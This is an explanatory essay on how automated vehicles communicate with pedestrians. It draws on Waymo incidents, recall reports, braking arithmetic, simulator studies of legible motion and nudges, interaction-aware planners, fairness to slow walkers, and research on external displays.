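On 23 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by NTSB, the US accident investigator. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, adds that the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and that Waymo reported minor injuries. The child and the car had almost no chance to negotiate, but NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough, given that children were arriving at a nearby primary school. People expect drivers near a school to anticipate children they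 cannot yet see, and obeying the speed limit meets only part of that expectation.

### Two accounts of a near miss

In 2026, CNN collected records of hundreds of incidents involving Waymo cars. According to Maxwell's summary of the investigation in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026), the cars had allegedly failed to yield to pedestrians, obstructed emergency crews and entered construction zones and flooded streets. San Francisco residents complained of close calls with schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

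Many of these reports are allegations, and each may have another side. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell* (Maxwell, 2026) gives both accounts of a disputed case in San Francisco's Noe Valley, where Ben Fisher was crossing a street with his two-year-old daughter on 28 August 2026. Fisher said his daughter fell just as a Waymo car began to move into the junction from a stop sign. He rushed forward with her pushchair to put himself between her and the car, which stopped about four metres away. The car appeared to signal that it was yielding, but he did not wait to find out whether it would stop. He believed she could easily have been killed.

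Waymo said that its sensors had detected both of them and that the car had already stopped before Fisher pushed the pushchair in front of it. The company could probably establish the order of events from its logs to within a fraction of a second, but that would not show that Fisher was unreasonable to step in. He had to judge from the car's movement whether it had detected a child on the ground, and he had just seen it set off.

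Even if Waymo is right that the car would not have hit the girl, the car failed to make that clear to her father or to the people shouting on the pavement. Parents may expect a driver who sees a small child in the road to stay stopped until the child has left it, even if there is enough room to start and stop again. The street is also part of a city programme that gives pedestrians and cyclists more use of the road, which may have strengthened that expectation.

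### Police officers and traffic that has stopped

In November 2026, Waymo issued two recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488 and reports that some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls were software updates, and The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that Waymo had already installed the update for hand signals.

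An officer's raised hand should be easier to interpret than a pedestrian's wave, because the officer isn't competing for the space and the law requires drivers to obey. The hard part may be retaining the instruction. A driver stopped by an officer knows to wait for another gesture, even if the officer turns away or the road ahead clears. If the cars stopped and then set off too soon, they made much the same mistake as the car that stopped for the family, though the software fault may have been quite different.

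Earlier that month, a Waymo car had tried to get past police who were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes how patrol cars with flashing lights do this by weaving slowly across all the lanes to create a gap in the traffic. Hogan, who wrote the article, had never heard of the practice when he first encountered it in California. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car, whose movement let him infer what the officer wanted. This is close to the skill Smith describes of seeing which rule the people present are applying.

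When the usual signals fail, everyone needs that skill at once. Maxwell's summary of the CNN investigation mentions that large numbers of robotaxis froze during a power cut across San Francisco. When the traffic lights are out at a junction, human drivers usually take turns by nodding and waving. A few stationary cars can disrupt this, because nobody knows whether to wait for them to take a turn.

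### What crash figures leave out

Waymo's overall safety record looks much better than these incidents suggest. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* cites the company's own estimates that, through the end of 2025, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. The article also attributes most of the recent serious crashes involving Waymo cars to human drivers' mistakes.

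These figures are strong evidence that misunderstandings with robotaxis rarely end in injury, but much weaker evidence of how often misunderstandings happen. A vehicle that always waited for pedestrians who didn't trust it would have a perfect crash record even though it negotiated very poorly.

Injury figures could miss a large number of failed negotiations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company gave 500,000 rides a week, each ride involved ten negotiations, and one negotiation in a hundred went wrong, with somebody jumping back or both parties waiting. There would be 50,000 failures a week, and if the car always stopped in time, none of them would appear in the injury figures.

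Other people also prevent crashes. The family jumped back onto the pavement, and cyclists in Aalborg left extra room for the shuttle. When people compensate for a vehicle's odd behaviour, they bear the inconvenience and its safety record improves. Sometimes other road users crash instead. Maxwell's report on Noe Valley also mentions an empty Waymo car that suddenly stopped in the middle of a Denver street, setting off a crash among three human-driven vehicles. Police did not blame the Waymo car, and cited one of the drivers for following too closely. That was probably the right legal decision, but drivers decide how closely to follow by assuming that the car in front won't stop without a visible reason.

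Near misses would be a better measure, but companies have little reason to publish them. Arizona lawmakers proposed a bill requiring companies to report near misses to regulators, but it failed. A count would also have to be compared with one for human drivers. Human drivers confuse pedestrians, block junctions and fail to yield every day, and hardly anyone files a complaint. The hundreds of incidents in CNN's investigation are therefore not enough to conclude that robotaxis negotiate worse than people do.

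A fair comparison would use video of human-driven and automated cars at the same crossings. Even if a car did well on injuries, it could do badly on four other things researchers could measure from the video: how long both parties stood still, how often the car set off again after stopping for someone, how often a pedestrian retreated, and how often anyone objected.

### Whether people exploit vehicles that yield

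Millard-Ball predicted that pedestrians would take advantage of vehicles that always stop. This has happened on a small scale. In the Danish trials, children teased the stewards by stepping out in front of the shuttle, knowing it would stop. A young man walked in front of a shuttle, made it brake, then paused on the other side to tie his shoelace. A cyclist rode into the path of another and smiled when it stopped about 20 centimetres from him. Hospital staff walked about the lobby as if the shuttles were not there.

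Some of this was play or provocation. The hospital staff and some regular users of the Aalborg path fit the prediction better, because they had learned that they did not need to wait. One steward found this understandable, saying that once people realise the shuttle will give way, they are "aware they have the right of way". He also worried about what would happen if the system failed, and remarked that nobody would step in front of a city bus like that.

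Villadsen and colleagues nevertheless describe such behaviour as the exception. Most people avoided stopping the shuttles when there was enough room for everyone. The regulars could recognise the shuttles and knew how they would react, which are the two conditions for the prediction, so their restraint counts against its strongest version. But the shuttles were slow, and people lost little by going round them. They would have more to gain by stepping out in front of a faster car in a narrow street.

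Hulse's observations in London also point to caution. The quicker starts that Harkin and colleagues measured are weak evidence that people were knowingly exploiting the vehicle's automation, because fewer than one in five had recognised it as automated.

Robotaxis offer the most realistic test, but the evidence so far consists mainly of incidents. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that vandals left one Waymo passenger helpless and in danger. People who attack a car that will not drive at them may be exploiting its caution, but they are not trying to cross the road sooner. San Francisco's pedestrians mostly complain that robotaxis have failed to yield. If Waymo's cars pass people who hold back and stop for people who move forward, they are not the always-yielding vehicles described in the prediction. Pedestrians may still learn to step out, because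 that would be the surest way to make the car stop.

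## Designing motion that others can read

Pedestrians would have less reason to step out and force a car to stop if they could see early that it was stopping anyway. Roboticists call motion "legible" when people watching can work out what the machine will do next. For a car approaching someone at the kerb, legibility depends mostly on when the car starts to brake, how hard it brakes and where it stops.

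### The arithmetic of a stop

A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers a distance d = v²/2a. The braking rate it needs to stop within that distance is therefore:

a = v²/2d

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), v² is about 193. Stopping over 60 m needs a deceleration of 193/120, or about 1.6 m/s², and stopping over 40 m needs 193/80, or about 2.4 m/s².

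Suppose two cars are each 60 m from where they will stop. One brakes at once, and the other holds its speed for 20 m before braking.

| | Brakes over 60 m | Brakes over 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| Braking rate | 1.6 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² |
| Speed 40 m before the stopping point | 41 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Speed 20 m before the stopping point | 29 km/h | 35 km/h |
| Time to cover the 60 m | 8.6 s | 7.2 s |

The driver who brakes early and gently starts to slow 1.4 seconds sooner but stops 1.4 seconds later. A pedestrian who won't move until the car has stopped therefore waits longer for this driver. Early braking saves time only if pedestrians recognise it and start crossing before the car stops.

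Passenger comfort limits how hard a car can routinely brake. In *Balancing comfort and efficiency* (Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge, 2026), 41 people rode in a real automated vehicle on a test track. They generally preferred braking at 1.5 or 2.5 m/s² to 3.5 m/s², but accepted the highest rate when a pedestrian came into view unexpectedly. Both stops in the table are close to the range they preferred, so comfort isn't a reason to choose one over the other.

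### Early and gentle, or late and firm

Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023) compared the two styles directly in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions*. Thirty people stood beside a virtual one-lane road as a driverless car approached at 25, 40 or 55 km/h from three or six seconds away. The car either braked from the start, held its speed and then braked harder, or did not brake at all. At 40 km/h and six seconds away, for example, early braking was 0.96 m/s² and late braking was 2.34 m/s². With either style, the car stopped 2.5 m from the participant.

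When the car was six seconds away, between half and three-quarters of participants crossed before any slowing was visible. About as many did so when the car never braked, so they were responding to the gap. Braking style mattered to those still at the kerb. More of them set off before the car stopped if it had braked from the start, while late braking mostly made them wait until it stopped.

In a second task, participants watched part of each approach and said whether the car was stopping or passing. They recognised early braking better, although late braking was always harder. To compare the two fairly, Tian and colleagues used a measure of how clearly a car's motion shows that it is stopping. It starts from the time the car would take to arrive at its present speed, D/v, where D is its distance from the pedestrian. People can estimate this time from how fast the car's image grows. The measure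 is the rate at which that time changes:

rate of change of D/v = −1 + aD/v²

When a car holds its speed, a is zero and the rate is −1, because the time to arrival falls by one second every second. When it brakes just hard enough to stop at the pedestrian, a = v²/2D and the rate is −0.5. Anything above −0.5 means the car will stop before reaching the pedestrian if it keeps braking equally hard. Participants were more likely to answer "stopping" as the rate rose. At similar rates, though, they judged early braking more accurately, perhaps because they had watched the car slow for longer and it was moving more slowly by then.

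The time people take to notice braking also depends on when timing starts. *Deceleration parameters and their applicability as informal communication signal* (Ackermann, Beggiato and colleagues, 2019) measured how long people took to detect that an approaching car was slowing. If timing starts when the brakes go on, firm braking should have an advantage because speed changes faster. If it starts when the pedestrian first sees the car, gentle braking has an advantage because it begins earlier. The second measure is the relevant one for designers, since a pedestrian at the kerb doesn't know when the software triggered the braking.

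Low speed can also mislead people. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, when the car held a steady 25 km/h and was six seconds away, nearly 90% of participants at first thought it was giving way. When it was three seconds away, 65% did. An automated vehicle that travels slowly out of caution may therefore look as if it is giving way when it is not going to stop.

### What drivers do when the pedestrian is real

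The car in that experiment followed a script, but *Using distributed simulations to investigate driver-pedestrian interactions and kinematic cues* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator so that 32 pairs of people could respond to each other. Both people in each pair imagined they were late for an important meeting. The pedestrian stepped into view when the car was three to seven seconds away, either at a zebra crossing or on an unmarked stretch of road. The researchers analysed 1,279 encounters.

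Drivers rarely did anything between yielding and carrying on. Their average braking clustered near 0.05 and 3.6 m/s² with a three-second gap, and near 0.16 and 2.6 m/s² with a five-second gap. Pedestrians tended to cross when drivers braked softly and early, or hard and late. When drivers braked softly and late, the car often went first.

The finding on soft, early braking needs careful interpretation. In that cluster, braking averaged 0.18 m/s², which takes less than 1 km/h off a car's speed each second, and peaked about 72 m away. A pedestrian could hardly have seen such slight braking. At the 48 km/h limit, a car 72 m away is more than five seconds from arriving, so many of these pedestrians may have crossed because the gap was large. The timing of the braking still predicted crossing after the researchers allowed for the gap, but the influence could run the other way, as Yang and colleagues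 acknowledge. Some drivers may have braked because the pedestrian had already begun to move.

Their result on late braking is more useful to a designer. A vehicle that has missed the chance to brake early should brake firmly, because pedestrians can easily mistake light braking at 30 m for the caution of a driver who doesn't intend to stop. Zebra markings had no significant independent effect once the analysis included what the driver did, although they still made people more willing to accept short gaps.

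### Moving towards or away from the pedestrian

Drivers also steered slightly differently depending on who went first. When the car went first, it was on average 0.24 m further from the pedestrian's side than its normal line, compared with 0.15 m when the pedestrian crossed first. Both averages are shifts away from the pedestrian, nine centimetres smaller when the driver yielded, although Yang and colleagues describe yielding drivers as moving towards the pedestrian. They suggest that drivers carry over a habit from walking. When two people's paths cross, the one who gives way passes behind the other, which for a driver means steering towards the side the pedestrian came from.

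Other research they cite suggests that people can use this cue when it is larger. In a survey by Fuest and colleagues (2018), 58% of drivers said they moved towards the centre of the road to show that they would not yield. In a Wizard-of-Oz study by the same group, pedestrians recognised that a car was yielding sooner when it also moved sideways. Sripada and colleagues (2021) found that people watching videos thought it more intuitive for a car that wasn't yielding to move away from the pedestrian than towards them.

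A planner could therefore add a small drift towards the kerb when the car yields and towards the centre when it does not. This drift should never be the only cue, because cars move sideways for many other reasons, such as potholes, parked cars and cyclists. The drift towards the kerb can also be misread, because a pedestrian who misses the braking sees a car heading towards them.

### Brief nudges

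A vehicle that plans to keep going might slow briefly to invite someone else to go first. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, tested such nudges on 19 drivers waiting to turn left in a simulator. An automated car with legal priority came towards them from 80 m away. In some trials it braked at 4 m/s² for one second, then accelerated back to its original speed over the next second.

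The nudge raised the odds that a driver would turn first by about 65%. A longer, two-second deceleration with no recovery multiplied them by about four and a half. But it made the drivers who turned first take about a quarter of a second longer to decide. It also drew by far the most complaints that the car was confusing or unintuitive, mostly from drivers who had decided to wait.

*In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) tested the same idea on people deciding whether to overtake on a rural road. Thirty drivers behind a slow car saw an oncoming vehicle 240 or 280 m away. The oncoming vehicle either held its speed or braked at 2.5 or 5 m/s² for two seconds, then regained its speed over the next two. Across 3,438 decisions, neither level of braking measurably changed how often people overtook or how long they took to decide.

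The stronger nudge slowed the oncoming car by 36 km/h, which is a large change, but distance probably made it hard to see. The rate at which a car's image grows is roughly proportional to its closing speed divided by the square of its distance, so the same change in speed is nine times harder to see at 240 m than at 80 m. Lee and Domeyer also suggest that people could not perceive the nudges well in the simulator. The benefit to the overtaking driver was also small, since even the stronger nudge gave them only 20 m of extra room.

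Neither experiment involved pedestrians, and nudges could be dangerous at crossings because the vehicle withdraws its offer to yield after a second or two. A driver turning left may have cleared the vehicle's path by then, but a pedestrian who needs two seconds to decide could step out just as the vehicle speeds up.

### Stopping short

A car that aims to stop well before the crossing point looks different long before it gets there. If it brakes at a constant rate to stop s metres short of the pedestrian, the measure that Tian and colleagues used becomes −1 + D/(2(D − s)). For a car 20 m from the pedestrian, this gives:

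- −0.50 if it will stop level with them
- −0.43 if it will stop 2.5 m short
- −0.17 if it will stop 8 m short

Tian and colleagues treated values up to −0.36 as little or no evidence of yielding, and values between −0.36 and −0.16 as increasingly clear evidence. By that standard, a pedestrian could see from 20 m that the third car was stopping, but not that the second was. The result does not depend on the car's initial speed, so stopping short improves the cue even when braking starts late.

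This fits the human crossing data that Wang, Ebel and colleagues used to check their simulated pedestrian. At the same speed, people set off earlier when the car began braking earlier and stopped further from the crossing. Those two features changed together, so we can't tell from the data how much each contributed.

A car can also stop too far back. At 15 metres, it may look as if it has parked, broken down or stopped to let out a passenger, and people may not realise it has stopped for them, as happened with the shuttle in the Danish hospital. Stopping five to eight metres away is a reasonable starting point, but the right distance will depend on what else on the street could explain the stop.

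### Creeping forward

Drivers also use small forward movements to claim a turn. *Human-Vehicle Interfaces* (Risto, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "movement gestures" for movements that drivers make specifically to communicate, and argues that developers of automated vehicles need to understand them.

Some evidence suggests that pedestrians give way to a car that moves forward at close range. In the trajectory data analysed in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), pedestrians gave way more than 60% of the time when a vehicle was within five metres and moving faster than 2.5 m/s (9 km/h). They were also more likely to give way if it was accelerating. Moving forward like this works partly because it frightens pedestrians, so it is a poor model for an automated vehicle that is meant to reassure them.

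Creeping more slowly is less threatening but more ambiguous. If most people take a steady 25 km/h as yielding, some will take walking pace as an invitation to go first. When the Danish shuttle moved back and forth at a campus stop, the waiting drivers could not tell whether it was going. A vehicle should therefore creep only after it has stopped, so that people can see it start to move, and only where it can stop again within a few centimetres.

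### Holding a decision once shown

Yang and colleagues' drivers mostly committed to either yielding or going first, which gave pedestrians something definite to respond to. By contrast, *Uncertainty on Display*, a 2025 experiment, tested an automated vehicle that expressed low confidence through its motion. Participants found the cue hard to interpret, probably because the braking was irregular. Pedestrians may see only erratic driving when an engineer meant the vehicle to be honest about its uncertainty.

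Sticking to a decision helps only if pedestrians can see what the vehicle has decided. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) examines 23 cases in which pedestrians hesitated in front of left-turning vehicles, nine of which were automated. The automated vehicles kept a smoother speed through junctions, but in several cases pedestrians slowed as the vehicle entered and kept slowing although it made no sudden movement. The study suggests that they saw no deceleration and concluded that the vehicle would not yield. With so few cases, this is only a plausible reading, but it is a reason not to assume that smooth motion is easy to read.

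A vehicle should hold to a signal that it will yield more firmly than to a signal that it will go. It must still brake if someone steps out after it has shown it will go. Once it has shown it will yield, however, it should need a much better reason to reverse course, because a pedestrian may already have acted on the signal. This approach fails when the person never meant to cross, since a car that keeps yielding to someone waiting for a bus will stay stopped until the bus arrives.

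### Breaking a deadlock after a wait

The vehicle therefore needs a way to end a standoff. In the repeated game of chicken, only chance ends a standoff between two identical parties. Lee and Domeyer suggest that irregular human behaviour may help people coordinate for this reason. Two automated vehicles with the same software and the same timer could set off together, stop together and keep doing so indefinitely. A small random difference in how long each waits would prevent this.

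With a pedestrian, the vehicle could combine the other tools. If it stops six metres short, it can wait several seconds, creep forward one metre, and pause again. The vehicle would then go if the pedestrian stays still or steps back from the kerb, but stop and restart the wait if they move towards the road. This sequence is a proposal, as none of the experiments above tested it with pedestrians.

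The family in the American video stood still for 11 seconds and began to walk just before the car moved off, which shows how a fixed waiting time could fail. Any fixed time will expire at the wrong moment for somebody, so the timer should only allow the vehicle to try a small movement. Whether the vehicle continues must depend on what the pedestrian does next.

### Planning for the other person's response

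A conventional planner predicts where a pedestrian will be and finds a path that avoids them. A response-aware planner, which engineers call an interaction-aware controller, also predicts how the pedestrian's behaviour will change with each thing the vehicle might do. It then works in a loop:

1. Generate several candidate motions for the next few seconds.
2. Use a model of human behaviour to predict the response to each one.
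3. Score each pair of motion and response for safety, delay and comfort.
4. Carry out the start of the best candidate, observe what happens and repeat.

An invented example shows why the second step matters. Suppose the vehicle has decided to yield and only has to choose a braking style. The planner expects these delays:

| Braking style | Chance the pedestrian crosses before the car stops | Delay if she does | Delay if she waits for a full stop | Expected delay |
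|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late and firm | 30% | 4 s | 9 s | 7.5 s |
| Early and gentle | 70% | 5 s | 10 s | 6.5 s |

Late braking is a second quicker whatever the pedestrian does, so a planner that ignored her response would always choose it. Early braking is better because it makes her more likely to cross early. If it raised that chance only to 50%, it would no longer be better, so choosing well depends on how accurately the planner predicts her response.

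*Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) describes a planner of this kind for crossings. The planner uses the same rate of change as Tian and colleagues to measure how strongly a motion suggests yielding. When the gap is very large, pedestrians will probably cross anyway, so the planner adds no special cue. In some other situations, it calculates that driving through is better. Between these cases, the gap is fairly small and the pedestrian might or might not cross. Comfortable braking may not persuade them, so the planner makes the vehicle's yielding more pronounced.

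Zgonnikov and colleagues offer a response model that such a planner could use for drivers turning left. It assumes that people add up evidence over time, with some random error, until the total reaches a threshold for going or waiting. A long time to arrival and a large distance push the total towards going. In the version that fitted best, drivers began about two-thirds of the way to the "go" threshold, which explains why they took much less time to decide to go than to decide to wait.

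The researchers fitted the model only to trials where the car held a steady speed or had a long acceleration or deceleration. The model still predicted most of what drivers did when the car made a brief nudge, though it overestimated how long they took to decide to wait. Predicting responses to new motions matters for planning because a planner will evaluate many motions that no experiment has included.

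### Testing such controllers with people

Engineers usually test these controllers against simulated people. If the simulated people follow the same model that the planner uses, the test mostly checks the planner against its own assumptions. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) found that tests with real people were usually small or shallow. One of the most influential controllers, by Sadigh and colleagues, had been tested with eight participants, who viewed the traffic from above.

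Scarì and colleagues proposed judging a controller in four areas and tried this on a modified version of the Sadigh controller. Ten pairs of people wore virtual-reality headsets and drove on a main road or joined it from a slip road. They believed their partner was always driving the other car, but in half of the encounters it was automated.

| Area | What the researchers measured | Result with the automated car |
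|---|---|---|
| Effect on the person | How safe people felt, reported with buttons on the steering wheel | They felt safe less often |
| How people perceive the vehicle | Whether they noticed differences between cars of different colours | 13 of 20 did, and several found the automated cars unpredictable or aggressive |
| Effort | Time spent looking at the other car | Significantly longer |
| Ability | Collisions and who merged first | 11 of the 14 collisions, though the difference was not significant |

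One participant said that an automated car "didn't know what he wanted to do". Of the 13 participants who noticed a difference, seven became more cautious and five tried to get ahead of the automated car, so a controller that assumes one typical response will be wrong about many people. A record of who merged first would not show most of these reactions.

The study is weaker evidence about controllers in general. The researchers had to adapt this one to a new simulator and retune it, and a better-tuned version might have driven less abruptly. They also left collisions out of the analysis of safety and effort, which removes the encounters where people probably felt worst. The experiment included no pedestrians, but the four areas would suit a crossing just as well, with head turns and retreats from the kerb in place of glances at the next lane.

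### Whether to copy informal norms

A vehicle could make its intentions clear and still go when local people think it should wait. The case for copying local norms is that other people plan around them. At a crossing where cars usually give way, a vehicle that doesn't is a hazard to anyone who expects it to. Yang and colleagues point to human drivers who run into the back of automated vehicles that obey the rules of the road but behave unexpectedly. They cite the argument that automated vehicles should negotiate at least as well as good human drivers who follow the rules.

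The word "good" matters there, because drivers' common practice includes failing to stop at crosswalks. The legal objection is strongest against norms that deny other people something the law gives them, as in the dispute over Waymo's cars at crosswalks. Norms that give people more than the law requires are much easier to defend. For example, some drivers in Leeds, Munich and Athens slowed for pedestrians despite having priority, and an automated vehicle can legally do the same.

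Copying can also be unfair to people who walk slowly. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* reports that pedestrians close to a vehicle were most likely to give way if they were moving slowly or slowing down, while those who were speeding up went ahead. A planner trained on such data could learn to treat a slow approach as a decision to wait. It would then drive past people with walking frames, people with small children and anyone being careful at every crossing.

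The data are weaker evidence of unfairness than they look. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026), a similar trajectory study, classifies pedestrians as yielding based partly on whether they slowed down or stepped back, so slowing and yielding are bound to be correlated. It also finds that vehicles yielded in 97.4% of interactions where the pedestrian was moving faster than the vehicle, but many of those vehicles may have been slow because they were already yielding. To find out whether slower walkers have to yield more often, researchers would need to compare fast and slow walkers who approach similar cars at the same distance, using their walking speed before they reacted.

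In the same study, pedestrians yielded more often to automated vehicles than to human-driven ones, perhaps because they were unsure what the vehicles would do. This pattern could become entrenched if a company trains its next planner on those encounters. The planner would learn that pedestrians wait and would have less reason to stop, so pedestrians would be right to wait. Zgonnikov and colleagues cite the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's point that even mundane choices have large effects when a whole fleet makes them.

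These objections concern who goes first, and they apply much less to copying how drivers show what they are about to do. A vehicle can brake as early and as visibly as a considerate local driver without copying that driver's readiness to ignore someone at a zebra crossing. The sensible default is to copy local cues closely, to copy local priority where it is at least as generous to pedestrians as the law, and to refuse norms that make people with legal priority or limited mobility wait. The vehicle will sometimes act differently from what local people expect, and it will then need a good way to break the deadlock.

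### From a norm to a requirement

Lee and Domeyer argue that research on these encounters needs clear criteria and thresholds if it is to influence design. Engineers cannot test an instruction like "yield considerately", so a usable requirement specifies the trigger, the vehicle's required response, the time allowed for it, and the measure of success.

*VLM-VPI* (2026), a system that uses an AI model to interpret camera images, has four levels of braking, from 0.2 to 1.0 g (about 2 to 10 m/s²), and sets the distances at which each begins separately for children, adults and older people. Before the vehicle moves off again, the system checks whether its path is clear and whether it has stood still for long enough at a safe distance. These limits are testable, but they depend on guessing a person's age from an image, and age is a poor guide to mobility. For example, a 30-year-old on crutches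 would get the adult thresholds. It would be safer to use the person's measured walking speed, and to assume a slow one when in doubt.

The following requirements put three of the tools above into the same form. The numbers are invented starting points that a developer would have to adjust through trials.

| | Show the decision early | Hold the offer | Break a deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The vehicle decides to yield at 50 km/h with at least 60 m to stop | It has slowed for a pedestrian, and nothing else obviously explains the slowing | Vehicle and pedestrian have both stood still for six seconds |
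| Behaviour | It brakes steadily at about 1.6 m/s² and stops five to eight metres short | It does not speed up until the pedestrian has left its path, walked away or waved it on, except to break a deadlock | It creeps forward one metre and pauses, and stops at once if the pedestrian moves towards the road |
| Time limit | Braking starts within half a second of the decision | None while the pedestrian is in the road | Somebody is on their way within 15 seconds |
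| Measure | Share of viewers who say "stopping" when the car is 20 m away | Restarts in front of a pedestrian per 1,000 offers | Length of the standoff, and how often pedestrians jump back |

The offer has no time limit while someone is crossing because any fixed limit would favour fast walkers. A 4.2 m lane, the width used in Tian and colleagues' experiment, takes three seconds to cross at 1.4 m/s and six at 0.7 m/s. A vehicle that moved off after four seconds would pass a test with students but would frighten a slower person walking with a stick, who would still be in the lane.

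Deciding when to hold an offer is the hardest judgement, because two people watching the same video may disagree about whether something else obviously explains why the vehicle slowed. A developer could have several local people label a set of recordings, then decide whether the vehicle passes the test using only the cases on which most of them agree.

Passing also takes more encounters than most experiments contain. If a vehicle makes n offers and never restarts in front of a pedestrian, the true restart rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that restarts happen less than once in 1,000 offers therefore takes about 3,000 offers without a failure. Simulation can easily generate that many, but only trials with people can show whether the simulated pedestrians hesitate where real ones do. Developers should also report results for slow walkers separately and include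 enough encounters to test that group. If one pedestrian in 20 walks slowly, 3,000 offers include only about 150 to slow walkers, and even with no failures among those, the true failure rate for that group could be as high as one in 50.

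## External displays and two-way signals

A stopped car can't signal by braking, and a car crawling in a queue can do so only slightly. In both cases, a pedestrian may want to know things that motion can't easily convey, such as whether the car has detected them or is about to move. In a deadlock, both parties have already used their movement cues without settling who goes first. When several people are waiting, each also has to work out whom the car has stopped for. An external display could help in all these situations if people notice it and read it correctly.

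Research on drivers' gaze suggests that a display replacing it would be most useful while the car is slowing down or waiting. De Winter and Dodou (2022), in *External human–machine interfaces*, describe an online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues (2022) in which eye contact from the driver made people more willing to cross at those times. Eye contact had no effect when the car was far away, and it did not persuade people to cross in front of a car that was moving off.

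### What 620 publications agree on

Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed 620 publications from 2014 to 2025, along with patents, concept cars, deployed vehicles and regulations. Pedestrians featured in 424 of the publications, drivers in 73 and cyclists in 51. Lights and screens were by far the most common designs. Only 43 publications focused on encounters with several pedestrians or vehicles, 14 on malfunctions and other harmful effects, and 10 on vehicles on real roads. Researchers have therefore paid little attention to some situations where displays seem most useful.

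Tran and colleagues compared the 55 reviews they collected. The reviews broadly agree that automated vehicles need to communicate with pedestrians somehow, that messages should be easy to understand, and that a vehicle should describe its own state or intention rather than tell people what to do. They disagree about whether the vehicle's motion communicates enough on its own, and about whether lights, text, icons or sounds work best. People have to learn what abstract lights mean, text only helps those who can read the language, and traffic noise can drown out sounds.

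Reviews of one field draw on many of the same experiments, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it may seem. Virtual reality studies tend to show clear benefits from displays, while physical prototypes and Wizard-of-Oz studies give more mixed results. Tran and colleagues found the studies too different to combine statistically, so they could not estimate how much displays help overall.

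One suggestion is to ask when displays are needed, for whom, and in what form, by analogy with the audible signals that help blind people use pedestrian crossings. Americans once argued over whether these signals were necessary, and even organisations representing blind people took opposing sides. The debate later moved on to which junctions should have them and what they should sound like. But audible signals helped people who could not see the visual signals, whereas most pedestrians can see a car braking. The comparison therefore best supports signals for people who can't easily read a car's motion, and a light would not help those who are blind.

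### The dispute over whether displays are needed

De Winter and Dodou collected three arguments against displays and five in favour. The first objection is that pedestrians already decide when to cross mainly by watching how cars move. They rarely use explicit signals and often can't see the driver, so a car without a driver doesn't need a display to replace one.

Two of the arguments in favour respond to this. One is that pedestrians do look at drivers, as eye-tracking in a parking garage showed, and the other is that a vehicle's motion can mislead them. Habibovic and Davidsson (2012) analysed 56 crashes at European junctions that involved pedestrians or cyclists. In 36 of them, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming that the driver had seen them. The second argument is stronger, though it doesn't prove that a display would have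 helped. An automated vehicle that reliably detected people and slowed down could also prevent such crashes, as de Winter and Dodou note.

The second objection is that designers cannot agree. One survey had found 70 display concepts by mid-2019. Many researchers recommend cyan because it has no established meaning in traffic, but some shades of it look green. Supporters argue that displays can signal more than "stopping" or "going", such as that a vehicle is driving itself or has detected someone. These extra messages may be useful, but they make it harder to agree on a standard.

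Two recent experiments used similar cyan light signals with conflicting meanings. In *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles* (Wilbrink and Oehl, 2026), a light band glowed steadily when the vehicle was driving itself and pulsed when it was going to yield. In *Designing Safer Pedestrian Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a steady light meant that the vehicle was yielding and a flashing one meant that it was not. Someone who had learned the first code could mistake the second vehicle's flashing light for a signal that it would yield.

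In the second experiment, 41 people in virtual reality pressed a button when they thought it was safe to cross between an ordinary car and an automated one behind it. They crossed earlier when the display indicated yielding and later when it indicated not yielding, but they did not feel safer. The researchers had explained the signals beforehand, so the results show that people will use a signal they have learned but don't show whether they could work out its meaning for themselves.

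The third objection is that displays can distract people, confuse them or make them too trusting. In practice, people may not notice them. De Winter and Dodou cite a study by Cefkin and colleagues (2019) in which pedestrians on a busy street often missed a vehicle's light strip. The two remaining arguments in favour are that displays let people cross sooner and that people want them. When Forke and colleagues (2021) asked people who had met an automated shuttle about its display, 17 called it necessary, eight called it helpful but not necessary, and five called it unnecessary. Such approval is weak evidence that displays work, since most of Cefkin's participants also liked the idea despite reporting that they hadn't noticed the light strip.

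### Earlier crossings and misplaced trust

De Winter and Dodou also describe a virtual-reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues (2019) that shows how a display can save time. Participants held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross in front of an approaching car. When the car yielded, it began braking 35 metres away, and the display changed to "yielding" at 50, 35 or 20 metres. The display helped most when it changed at 50 metres, because participants could see the signal before the car began braking.

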